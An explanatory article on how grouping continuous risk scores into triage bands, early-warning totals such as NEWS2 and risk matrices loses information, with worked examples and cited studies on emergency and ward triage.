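# How Coarse Risk Categories Discard Information in AI-Assisted Triage

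## How a triage model's assessment becomes a category

Triage means sorting cases by how soon they need attention and from whom, before anyone has fully assessed them. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort. The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024) traces the practice to the French revolutionary wars of the 1790s. In a modern emergency department, a nurse sees each patient soon after arrival, usually before any diagnosis, and assigns a category, often a number from one to five. The category largely determines the order in which patients are treated.

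An AI triage system typically uses much the same information as a triage nurse to estimate how likely a patient is to come to harm, then reports a level, such as 3, medium or amber. The estimate is usually much finer than the level, so a patient whose risk is estimated at 6% and another at 18% may be shown at the same level. How much that matters depends on who reads the level, what they do about it, and how many other patients are waiting.

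### From case data to action

Three emergency departments in one US health system introduced an AI triage system between 2021 and 2023. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) is an economic evaluation, but it clearly describes the steps the system follows. Some of its authors work for the diagnostics company Danaher.

The case data are the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, main complaint and any active medical problems. Each site has its own machine-learning model, which uses these data to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit the patient. These probabilities are **scores**, meaning numbers that a model or checklist gives a case before it is grouped into a category.

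Many checklists produce a points total rather than a probability. Bonnett, Snell and colleagues, in *A guide to presenting clinical prediction models*, point out that "high risk" on a points total is uninformative until someone states what absolute risk the points stand for. A **calibrated probability** is a predicted risk that matches observed frequency, so about one in ten cases given 10% has the outcome. It describes a group, so even when a doctor reads it out to one patient, nobody knows whether that patient will have the outcome. For a patient whose predicted five-year risk of death is 30%, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest a wording along these lines: of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model predicts that 30 will die within five years.

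The American system then recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent, for patients whose probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. For the remaining patients, it uses the probability of admission to decide between levels 3, 4 and 5. A **cut-point** is the score at which one level ends and the next begins. A **band** is any one of the few ordered categories, whether the screen labels it with a number, a colour or a word.

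The nurse sees the recommended level within seconds, with a short explanation of the reasons for it, and can choose another. The nurse's choice affects the patient's next few hours. Patients at levels 1 and 2 have priority for immediate evaluation, and many at levels 4 and 5 go to a fast track where they may not need a bed. Patients at level 3, which Levin and colleagues call "the ambiguous category", take the ordinary route and wait longer. Level 3 held 48.8% of visits in the 180 days before the system was introduced and 39.7% in the 180 days after, while the share at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Some of this shift may have other causes.

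**Under-triage** is placing a case in a less urgent band than it warrants, and **over-triage** is placing it in a more urgent one. The Department of Health and Aged Care notes that under-triage endangers the patient, while over-triage endangers the other patients in the waiting room.

The early-warning score NEWS2 groups each measurement into a point value, adds up the points, and then groups the total into a risk category. Language models can assign a category without showing a score. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (2025), models named one of five triage levels directly from a case description. This leaves no stated probability or cut-point to inspect.

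Research has concentrated on the early steps. In *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems*, Siira found 86 publications on automated history-taking and triage up to September 2022. Only six of them tested or demonstrated a system in a relevant clinical setting. That count is now old, but it helps explain why researchers know far more about how well models score cases than about what happens to the scores afterward.

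### Five-level triage scales

The bands often predate the software. Box Hill Hospital in Melbourne introduced a three-category scale in the 1970s and later expanded it to five. After several revisions, this became Australia's national scale in 1994 and the Australasian Triage Scale in 2002. It also formed the basis of the Manchester and Canadian scales. According to the Department of Health and Aged Care, five-category scales are more reliable than three-category ones.

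Each category on the Australasian scale sets a maximum waiting time. Category 1 means immediate care, and categories 2 to 5 mean care within 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The cut-points between categories are mostly clinical descriptions. In one of the department's training cases, a 20-year-old is drowsy and disoriented after a seizure, which puts him in category 2. If he were alert again, the description "seizure (now alert)" would put him in category 3, and his maximum wait would increase from 10 minutes to 30.

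The American scale works differently. The Emergency Nurses Association, in its *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), reports that 94% of US emergency departments use the index, which takes the nurse through up to four questions:

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
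3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? None gives level 5, one gives level 4, and more than one gives level 3.
4. Are the vital signs worrying? For an adult, a pulse above 100 is enough to make the nurse reconsider the level.

For the third question, a blood count and an electrolyte test count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. The index does not set a waiting time for any level.

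On the Australian scale, a "3" means that care should start within half an hour, while on the American scale it means that the patient seems stable and will need at least two kinds of hospital resources. The American scale also switches from measuring danger to measuring workload between levels 2 and 3. Nurses find it hard to apply, and the Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which they assigned the right level 59% of the time. A model trained on nurses' past ratings is therefore trained on their mistakes too.

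### Risk, urgency and confidence

Someone reading a triage screen wants to know how likely the patient is to come to harm, how soon the patient needs help, and how certain each of those estimates is, but sees only one word, such as "medium."

A patient can have a high probability of harm without needing urgent care. A patient with advanced cancer may be far more likely to die this year than a patient with a severe allergic reaction, but the allergic reaction needs treatment first. The Department of Health and Aged Care defines urgency as how quickly staff must see a patient to prevent the patient from getting worse or suffering more. It treats severity of illness separately, so a severely ill patient may not be especially urgent. Roberts, Pelkonen and colleagues make the same distinction in *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage*. They define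 severity as the burden that the disease places on the body at a given moment, whereas urgency also depends on how the illness is likely to progress and whether early treatment would help. Their study protocol has clinicians rank the same ten patients twice, once by severity and once by urgency.

Confidence is harder to separate from risk, because a probability already expresses a kind of doubt. A prediction of 10% leaves open whether the patient will deteriorate, but there can also be doubt about how firmly the data support 10% rather than 3% or 30%. Riley and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury, whose risk of death or severe disability within six months is 59% according to a published model. The 95% uncertainty interval runs from 47.7% to 69.3%, and the risk is high anywhere in that range. If the interval had run from 8.1% to 89.1%, the prediction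 would have been of little use to the doctor, yet the best estimate and the risk band could have been the same. Intervals this wide are most likely when the model was developed with data from few patients, or when the patient has an unusual combination of characteristics.

"Medium" can therefore mean a moderate risk that the system has estimated well, a serious problem that is developing slowly, or a case that the system could not assess reliably. The moderate risk may call for observation and the slow problem for an appointment, but in the third case somebody needs to find out more. An **unclear category** is a status, separate from the risk levels, for cases that the system cannot place reliably and that an expert should place instead. Using it amounts to **deferral**, which means that the system hands a case to a human expert instead of deciding it.

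### A worked example

Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 patients one of seven scores for risk of deterioration, and the hospital has set cut-points at 5% and 20%. The numbers are invented and chosen so that the sums come out whole.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients who deteriorate | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | Low |
| 4% | 250 | 10 | Low |
| 6% | 100 | 6 | Medium |
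| 10% | 60 | 6 | Medium |
| 18% | 50 | 9 | Medium |
| 25% | 24 | 6 | High |
| 50% | 16 | 8 | High |
| **All** | **1,000** | **50** | |

The staff see only the last column. If they also know how each band has turned out in the past, they know this much:

| Band | Patients | Patients who deteriorate | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 750 | 15 | 2% |
| Medium | 210 | 21 | 10% |
| High | 40 | 14 | 35% |

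Patients in the high band are more than seventeen times as likely to deteriorate as patients in the low band. But a patient at 6% is in the same band as a patient at 18%, who is three times as likely to deteriorate. The patient at 18% is in a different band from a patient at 25%, even though their risks are much closer. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) describes both effects in medical research. Grouping hides variation inside each group and makes patients just either side of a cut-point appear "very different rather than very similar".

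Band averages can also mislead. A reader who takes "medium" to mean the band's average risk of 10% will be right about 60 of its 210 patients, but will overestimate the risk for 100 and underestimate it for 50. No patient in the high band has that band's average risk of 35%.

Of the 50 patients who deteriorate, 15 were in the low band. Anyone reviewing those cases afterwards might call them under-triaged, but the model's scores were correct. It gave these patients a risk of 1% or 4%, and among 750 people at such risks, about 15 will deteriorate. The loss from grouping is separate and would exist even if every score were perfect, as every score is here.

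### Reasons for using bands

Hospitals had good reasons for adopting bands, and those reasons still apply when the model improves. The most obvious is speed, because a triage nurse works under time pressure, in noise and with frequent interruptions, and can read a level faster than a probability with an interval around it. Bonnett and colleagues recognise that colour-coded charts leave information out, but credit them with letting staff sort patients quickly. Altman and Royston, who object to grouping in statistical analysis, also accept that labelling a patient "hypertensive" is helpful in clinical practice.

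Levels also give staff a shared shorthand. The Emergency Nurses Association gives the example of a triage nurse who tells the charge nurse, "I need a bed for a level-1 patient". The charge nurse understands at once that the patient is unstable, without hearing the details of the case. A request for a bed for "a 31% patient" would need further explanation. The shorthand is also useful when a shift changes, or when two nurses are triaging side by side and their patients have to join one queue. *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* (2024) adds that patients and policy makers find groups easier to understand than a continuous scale.

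Categories also let a hospital attach a waiting time, a treatment area or a call to a senior doctor to each of five levels and train everyone in these responses, which it could not easily do for a hundred percentages. This works well when the cut-point is near the **action threshold**, the probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting, given the consequences of acting unnecessarily and of failing to act. But because each level requires a set response, staff who cannot deliver it may change the patient's level instead. The Emergency Nurses Association describes colleagues pressing triage nurses to downgrade patients when the department is crowded, and calls the practice dangerous but not uncommon.

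The last reason is that a precise number can overstate the model's precision. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, a study of heart disease prediction in English primary care, found that individual patients' risks changed considerably with the modellers' choices, such as which variables to include and how to handle missing data. The usual population-level performance measures did not reveal this. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (2026) argues that when outcomes are rare and data are limited, simple thresholds that clinicians have set in advance may be more stable and reproducible than a continuous model. When an estimate varies this much, displaying it as "17.3%" would be misleading, while "medium" implies less precision.

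The argument is fair but limited, because imprecision also affects which category a patient is put in. In the English study, the choice of model could wrongly put as many as 3.8 million patients above the treatment threshold for statins. Riley and colleagues describe a man who wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The usual calculation gives 5.1%, so he has the biopsy, but a calculation that allows for the model's uncertainty gives 4.7%, so he does not. Imprecision of this size makes no visible difference for a patient in the middle of a band, but it decides the category for a patient near the edge, and that category looks just as definite as everyone else's.

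## How much information grouping removes

The bands in the worked example were accurate on average, but they hid differences between patients. Statisticians have measured this kind of loss since at least the 1950s, mostly in research data, and their results give a rough idea of how much information is lost with two, three or five triage levels.

### Variance kept by two to five groups

The simplest case is a measurement X with a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve that adult height roughly follows. Scale X so that its mean is 0 and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. Suppose some outcome tends to rise in a straight line with X. A researcher splits patients at the median, which is also 0, and records only which half each patient is in.

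The best remaining guess at a patient's X is the average for that half. To find it for the upper half, integrate x times the height of the bell curve from 0 upwards, which gives 1/√(2π), and divide by the share of patients in that half:

1/√(2π) ÷ 1/2 = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

The average for the lower half is −0.80. Every guess is therefore 0.80 away from the mean, and the variance of the guesses is the square of that, 2/π, or about 0.64. The other 36% of the original variance was within the halves, and the researcher can no longer see it. If the correlation between X and the outcome is r, X explains r² of the variance in the outcome, and the split version explains about 0.64r².

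*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) expresses the loss from dichotomising, or grouping into two, as an equivalent loss of cases. (Its abstract prints the factor as .647, apparently a misprint for .637.) Under representative conditions, splitting one variable at the mean reduces a study's statistical power, or ability to detect a real relationship, as much as discarding 38% of its cases would. Splitting the outcome as well is like discarding 60%. Altman and Royston estimate that a single median split is like discarding about a third of the data. In their example from primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, a model that used the blood level of bilirubin as a continuous number explained 31% more of the variability than one that split it at the median. The theoretical figure for a single normally distributed predictor is 57% more, but Cohen expected losses in real data to be somewhat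 smaller than in theory.

A cutoff away from the middle of the distribution discards more information. Separating the top tenth of a normally distributed measurement from the rest keeps only 34% of the variance, which matters for any alarm that should go off for only a few patients.

More groups help, up to a point. The statistician D. R. Cox (1957) asked how to place the boundaries so that a small number of groups retains as much information as possible. For a normal measurement, the best boundaries give these figures:

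| Groups | Best cut-points (standard deviations from the mean) | Variance kept | Gain over one group fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% | |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% | 17 points |
| 4 | 0 and ±0.98 | 88% | 7 points |
| 5 | ±0.38 and ±1.24 | 92% | 4 points |

The gains from adding groups shrink because the early cuts divide very wide groups, while the later ones divide groups that are already fairly narrow. Eubank's *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* treats grouping as replacing a slope with flat steps. The squared error within a step grows with the square of its width, so a group half as wide has only about a quarter of the hidden variance. Altman and Royston accept that with four or five groups the loss "can be quite small". The figures also apply beyond correlations. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984) point out that the same expression appears in work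 on how well grouped measurements tell two classes apart, and on how efficiently a test detects a trend across groups.

For a normally distributed measurement, these percentages are the most variance that grouping can retain, and nobody chooses triage cut-points to maximise retained variance. Predicted risks also tend to be heavily skewed, with many patients near zero and a few much higher. The calculation is therefore worth repeating for the 1,000 patients in the worked example.

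### The loss in the worked example

The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a score separates patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In the example, 50 patients deteriorate and 950 do not, so there are 47,500 ways to pair a patient who deteriorates with one who does not. With the original seven scores, the patient who deteriorates has the higher score in 35,361 pairs, and the two patients tie in 6,304. Counting each tie as half gives 38,513, and dividing by 47,500 gives an AUROC of 0.811. The same calculation for three bands and for two groups split at either cut-point gives the rest of this table. The last column shows how much of the variance in predicted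 risk remains.

| Grouping | Pairs tied | AUROC | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven scores | 13% | 0.811 | 100% |
| Low, medium, high | 32% | 0.759 | 80% |
| Two groups, split at 5% | 39% | 0.737 | 45% |
| Two groups, split at 20% | 71% | 0.626 | 62% |

Grouping a single score turns some ordered pairs of patients into ties but never reverses their order. Each tie counts as half a correct ordering in AUROC, which falls because most of the newly tied pairs were in the right order before. The three bands do reasonably well on both measures, and their 80% happens to be close to the 81% ceiling for a normal measurement.

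Which two-group split is better depends on the measure. Splitting at 20% separates the 40 patients at greatest risk from the other 960. This preserves most of the variance because those 40 patients' risks are so far from the average, but it leaves 36 of the 50 patients who will deteriorate indistinguishable from the rest of the lower group. Splitting at 5% puts risks of 6% and 50% in the same group, but it places 35 of the 50 in the upper group, so it orders many more pairs correctly.

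A given number of bands does not remove a fixed percentage of the information. *Bins* (2026), a work of economic theory on how to use a limited vocabulary when information matters for decisions, makes the general point that limited capacity forces some loss, but the arrangement of the categories determines which information is lost. It gives the example of a sensor that measures temperature precisely but has only four bins for reporting it. Someone worried about frost would want the boundaries in a different place from someone worried about overheating.

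### Why later processing cannot restore it

A hospital cannot recover the lost detail by feeding only the bands into a second, better model. The patient at 6% and the patient at 18% are both labelled "medium", so any procedure that receives only the band has to treat them alike. Replacing "medium" with the band's average risk of 10% is useful, but it gives both patients the same estimate.

In information theory, this is called the data processing inequality. A further processing step can preserve or lose information about the outcome, but cannot add any. Measured as mutual information, the three bands in the example keep about 81% of the information the seven scores contain about who will deteriorate, and later steps that use only the bands cannot recover the rest.

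The statistician David Blackwell proved a related result in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision, however serious each kind of error is, if and only if someone could produce the second source's reports from the first's without knowing the truth, adding random noise if necessary. Anyone with the score and the cut-points can work out the band, so a person with the score can do everything that a person with only the band can do, but not the reverse. This still holds when the nurse knows other things about the patient, because the nurse could use that knowledge with the score too.

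Under Blackwell's theorem, a score is at least as useful as its band, but the two are equally useful when everyone in the band needs the same response. The theorem also assumes a user who makes perfect use of the information on the screen, and a tired nurse may do better with a word than with a decimal. Even in these cases, the lost detail can't be recovered from the band without returning to the patient or the original record, which is a good reason for a hospital to store the score even if it displays only the band.

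Sometimes no exact number was ever recorded. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another terminal event had occurred first. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven categories: zero, up to 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–25%, 25–50%, or above 50%.

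To train a model on these answers, the researchers converted each range to a number. They used the top of the range, so "10–25%" became 0.25. They assigned 0.75 to the highest category, which had no stated top. An expert who estimated 55% and another who estimated 95% would both have been recorded as 0.75, and no one could tell from the answers whether that was too high or too low.

The number used to represent each risk range can make a large difference to one patient's average. Suppose three experts choose "up to 1%", "1–5%" and "10–25%". Averaging the tops of these ranges gives about 10%, while averaging the bottoms gives under 4%.

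The choice of number to represent each range mattered much less for the study's main comparison. Shen and colleagues rescored their models' existing predictions using the bottoms and midpoints of the ranges, and the average error changed by a few hundredths at most. The models trained with expert answers still agreed with the experts far better than those trained without them. They did not retrain the models on the alternative numbers, so the check covers only the evaluation.

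One of the study's analyses divided patients by whether experts put their chance of recovery above 1%, a clinically important threshold. This needed no conversion because the scale already had a boundary at 1%. All the experts put the chance at or below 1% for 518 patients, all put it above 1% for 225, and they disagreed about the other 686. If the threshold had been 3%, an answer of "1–5%" would not have shown which side of it the expert's estimate was on.

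### Cut-points chosen from the data

Altman and Royston say that researchers should never try several cut-points and choose the "optimal" one by the smallest P value, the usual measure of statistical significance. Every sample contains chance fluctuations, and this search favours a cut-point where chance has exaggerated the difference between the groups. The result is likely to look significant when it is not, the estimated difference will be too large, and its confidence interval will be too narrow. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei likewise warn of "serious bias".

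The biostatistician Frank Harrell keeps a list of the problems with categorising at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. He notes that if a researcher searches for the cut-point with the smallest P value and reports a P value of 0.05, the true chance of a false positive can easily be above 0.5, rather than the expected 0.05.

These cut-points also fail to replicate. Harrell's list quotes a review of studies that used the S-phase fraction, the share of tumour cells copying their DNA, to judge prognosis in breast cancer. The studies used 19 different cut-points, some chosen only because they were optimal in one data set. A meta-analysis of another breast cancer marker, cathepsin-D, included 12 studies with 12 different cut-points. A doctor told that a patient was "high" on either marker would have needed to know which cut-point the laboratory used.

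A hospital that tunes its triage bands on last year's patients should likewise expect the bands to separate next year's patients less well than the tuning suggested, especially if few patients had the outcome. The hospital can avoid this by setting cut-points in advance for clinical reasons, as *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* suggests for small datasets.

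### Research analysis and bedside use

*The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, a post by Erik van Zwet on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes his study with Harrell and Stephen Senn of 21,435 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. About a third had a numerical outcome, such as blood pressure, and two thirds had a binary one. The trials with binary outcomes had more participants on average, but their standard errors were larger and fewer of their results were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that trialists recruit extra patients to compensate for binary outcomes, but not enough.

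This comparison does not give a single figure for how much medicine loses by grouping, because the two sets of trials studied different questions and some outcomes, such as death, are binary. The loss is avoidable when trials measure a number and then split the results into two groups, for instance by counting patients as "responders" if they improved by more than a set amount.

A commenter on the post objected that comparing two proportions might detect an effect that a standard comparison of averages would miss. For example, a treatment could make patients' results more variable without changing the average, and the share of patients below some cut-point could then rise from 31% to 40%. Van Zwet agreed that this can happen, but pointed out that other tests can detect a change in variability. Those tests need the original numbers, so the example shows a weakness of comparing only averages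 but doesn't justify discarding the data.

Research analysts can nearly always keep the numbers ungrouped, but bedside staff eventually have to choose an action. Although critical of grouping in statistical models, the review *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) accepts that clinical decisions often require categories. However, the evidence behind a yes-or-no decision does not itself have to be reduced to two categories. Another commenter on van Zwet's post compares a doctor to a track coach, who has to decide whether to select a runner but does not relabel her stopwatch "fast" and "slow".

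The same discussion gives a clinical example: doctors use a blood test for the enzyme lipase to help diagnose acute pancreatitis, with a cut-point of 300 units. Results above 300 reportedly have a **likelihood ratio** of about 9, meaning that they multiply the odds of the disease by about nine. That figure is an average over everyone above the cut-point, including people with results of 3,000. According to the commenter, a result of 301 has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If a patient's probability of pancreatitis was 20% before the test, a result of 301 should leave it near 20%, but a doctor who saw only "positive" would raise it to about 69%.

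### Combining bands in a risk matrix

Grouping one score creates ties, but grouping two scores and then combining them can put cases in the wrong order, which is worse.

The best-studied example is the **risk matrix**, a table with levels of likelihood along one side, levels of severity along the other, and a priority in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox lists uses including terrorism, highway construction and climate change. He notes that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to use these tables, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

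Suppose that likelihood runs from 0 to 100% and severity from 0 to 100 points of harm, and that "high" means above 50 on either scale. Two lows make a low priority, one high makes a medium priority, and two highs make a high priority. Now compare two hazards:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% (low) | 40 points (low) | 14 points | Low |
| B | 60% (high) | 15 points (low) | 9 points | Medium |

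Every rating follows the rules, yet the matrix ranks B above A, even though A has over 50% more expected harm. A is fairly close to the cut-point on both scales, and grouping discards that information on each. B is over the cut-point on one scale and gets the higher rating there, while its very low severity gets the same rating as A's 40 points.

Such reversals become systematic when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the common hazards are mild and the serious ones rare. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that a random ranking can then beat the matrix. For example, if likelihood and severity always add up to 75, as they do for A and B, every hazard that the small matrix above rates low has an expected harm between 12.5 and about 14 points, while every hazard it rates medium has less than 12.5. The matrix therefore gets every comparison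 between the two levels backwards, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

Real hazards will not lie so neatly on a line, and a matrix may still be good enough to separate extreme cases. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's criticism using the risk of infection from tainted blood, acknowledge that a matrix can help people discuss risks and tell high ones from low ones. It is weakest when someone uses it to rank many cases, or when one risk is vastly greater than the rest. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that labels can conceal a risk that is orders of magnitude larger than the others, since there is no label above the highest one.

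The order of the steps therefore matters for triage. If a system multiplies likelihood by severity and then groups the result, A and B may end up in the same band, but B can never end up above A. A system that groups each measurement before combining them may put B above A.

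## Early-warning scores, which group twice

Each time nurses in English hospitals record a patient's vital signs, they group the measurements and then combine them into a **National Early Warning Score** (NEWS), which is used to spot patients who are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians introduced NEWS in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. According to the review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, NHS England requires ambulance services and acute hospitals to use NEWS2.

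NEWS2 does not use AI, but AI systems that predict deterioration are usually compared with it. Its cut-points are public, and researchers have tested them on millions of sets of vital signs.

### From seven readings to one response

The nurse takes seven readings and gives each one 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal. *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues) lists the points below for the original NEWS, with new confusion added here for NEWS2.

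| Reading | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
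| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, or not fully awake |

NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for patients whose respiratory failure raises carbon dioxide in the blood, because too much oxygen can harm them.

The nurse adds up the points to get a total between 0 and 20, which falls into a band. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls a total of 0 to 4 low risk, 5 or 6 medium, and 7 or more high. Low-risk patients need only a response from the ward's own staff. Medium-risk patients need an urgent response from someone competent to treat acutely ill patients, and high-risk patients need a team with critical care skills. The band depends only on the total, except that a patient with a low total who scores 3 points on any single reading goes into a "low–medium" band, which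 calls for an urgent response from the ward.

The points and the bands have different origins. Holland and Kellett (2023), in *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score*, explain that the points are slightly changed from a score that researchers derived mathematically from 198,755 sets of vital signs. Experts chose the responses attached to the totals based on their opinions, without taking the resulting workload into account.

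### Two patients with the same total

Here are two invented patients who both score 5:

| Reading | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 21 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 97% | 0 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.1°C | 1 | 36.8°C | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 125 | 0 | 78 | 3 |
| Pulse per minute | 91 | 1 | 128 | 2 |
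| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5** | | **5** |

Patient A could have a mild chest infection, and Patient B could be bleeding internally. Both are at medium risk and should have hourly observations and an urgent review.

All four of patient A's abnormal readings are only just abnormal. If her breathing rate were one breath per minute lower, her oxygen saturation one percentage point higher, her temperature a tenth of a degree lower and her pulse one beat per minute slower, her total would be 0, and her next observations could wait 12 hours. Patient B's blood pressure of 78 is far below the cut-point, but it scores the same 3 points as a pressure of 90 would, and a further fall would not add to his total.

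Adding up the points then hides which readings were abnormal. Holland and Kellett note that a doctor called to a patient with a raised score has to check which readings raised it to work out what is wrong.

The total also doesn't show how a patient's condition has changed. Patient A may have scored 8 yesterday and be recovering, while patient B may have scored 0 four hours ago and be getting worse. Even a nurse who compares successive totals can miss an early change, because systolic pressures of 150 and 112 both score 0, so a fall from one to the other adds nothing to the total.

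The bands remove more detail. Holland and Kellett give pooled figures for how many observations, and how many deaths within 24 hours, lie at or above totals of 3, 5 and 7. Subtracting one from the next gives the share in each range:

| Total | Band | Share of observations | Share of deaths within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Low | 73% | 12% |
| 3–4 | Low | 18% | 15% |
| 5–6 | Medium | 5% | 17% |
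| 7 or more | High | 4% | 56% |

Patients with a total of 3 or 4 are about five times as likely to die within a day as patients with a total of 0 to 2, but both groups are rated "low" unless a single reading scores 3. The "high" band covers every total from 7 to 20.

### Reducing each vital sign to normal or abnormal

Jarvis and colleagues tested whether grouping readings into two levels loses more information than grouping them into four. At a hospital in Portsmouth, they made binary versions of 36 published early-warning scores, including NEWS, in which a normal reading scores 0 and any abnormal reading scores 1. They compared how well the original and binary versions predicted death, cardiac arrest and unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours, using 1.56 million sets of vital signs from 68,576 hospital stays.

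Most binary versions had a lower AUROC than the originals, but the losses were often small. Binary NEWS had a higher AUROC than the standard version of every other score, and only the full NEWS did better. One binary version beat its original, which gave up to 9 points for age. The researchers suspect those points did not match the real risks in Portsmouth, so shrinking them helped.

The loss is small, probably because serious illness tends to disturb several vital signs at once. Counting the abnormal ones gives a rough measure of severity, even without knowing how abnormal each one is. The comparison also starts from NEWS scores, which are already coarse, so it shows that going from four levels to two loses little information but can't show how much was lost by grouping the original readings.

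The workload was a different matter. A trigger of 3 on Binary NEWS came closest to the usual trigger of 5 on NEWS:

| | NEWS, 5 or more | Binary NEWS, 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with an adverse outcome that had a trigger in the 24 hours before | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| Observation sets that trigger | 10.2% | 11.8% |
| Patients who trigger each day | 118 | 145 |

Binary NEWS caught about as many adverse outcomes, but with 15% more triggers and 27 more patients to review every day. A small loss of accuracy can have this effect because adverse outcomes are rare. In a sample of one random observation set per stay, **specificity** (the share of observation sets without a later adverse outcome that do not trigger) fell from 94.2% to 92.9%. False alarms therefore rose from 5.8% to 7.1% of those sets, an increase of more than a fifth.

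An average can hide cases like those of the invented patients. On Binary NEWS, patient A scores 4 and triggers a review, while patient B, with a blood pressure of 78, scores 2 and does not. The single-reading rule cannot trigger a review for him either, because no reading can score 3 on the binary scale.

Jarvis and colleagues suggest that a binary score might still help on wards where staff add up points on paper, since simpler sums could mean fewer mistakes. Where a computer does the arithmetic, they expect a binary score only to add work. By the same argument, an AI triage system has little reason to coarsen its inputs to make calculation easier.

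### Single extreme readings

The rule about single readings is meant to restore some of the information the total hides. It would catch patient B if his pulse were normal and his total only 3. The Portsmouth team (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues) tested the rule in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, using an earlier collection of 942,887 observation sets from 45,678 hospital stays.

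Patients whose total of 3 came from a single reading had about a quarter the odds of an adverse outcome compared with patients whose total was 5 (odds ratio 0.26). Patients with a total of 4 that included a single 3 had about half the odds (odds ratio 0.53). The total mattered more than how the points were spread across readings, and the odds roughly doubled with each extra point.

Adding the single-reading rule to a trigger of 5 would have raised calls to doctors from 220 to 307 a day, or 40%. The number of adverse outcomes with a warning would have risen from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, or 3%. That is nearly 1,000 extra calls for each extra outcome detected, compared with about 74 calls per outcome when doctors respond only to totals of 5 or more.

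These figures may understate the danger of a single extreme reading. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and a very low blood pressure is both more worrying and easier to treat than several slightly abnormal readings, so some patients may have done well because someone had already intervened. The 3-point group is also open-ended, so it mixes a systolic pressure of 90 with one of 60. Jarvis and colleagues propose keeping a rule for single readings but setting its cut-points at more extreme values. This would in effect add another level at the dangerous end of the scale, where NEWS has the least detail.

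### How well a total of 5 works

A trigger of 5 looked excellent in Portsmouth, where its **sensitivity** (the share of adverse outcomes preceded by a trigger) was about 93%, but much worse in Birmingham. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, by Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, examined 100,362 admissions to one hospital there between November 2018 and July 2019. Staff recorded NEWS2 but still used an older score to decide when to call for help, so responses to NEWS2 did little to distort the results.

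In the main analysis, the researchers used only the first score in each 24 hours and left out scores from patients with a decision not to attempt resuscitation, who accounted for 88% of the deaths outside intensive care. A total of 5 or more then had a sensitivity of 46%, and staff would have had to evaluate 52 patients to find one who died or went to intensive care within a day.

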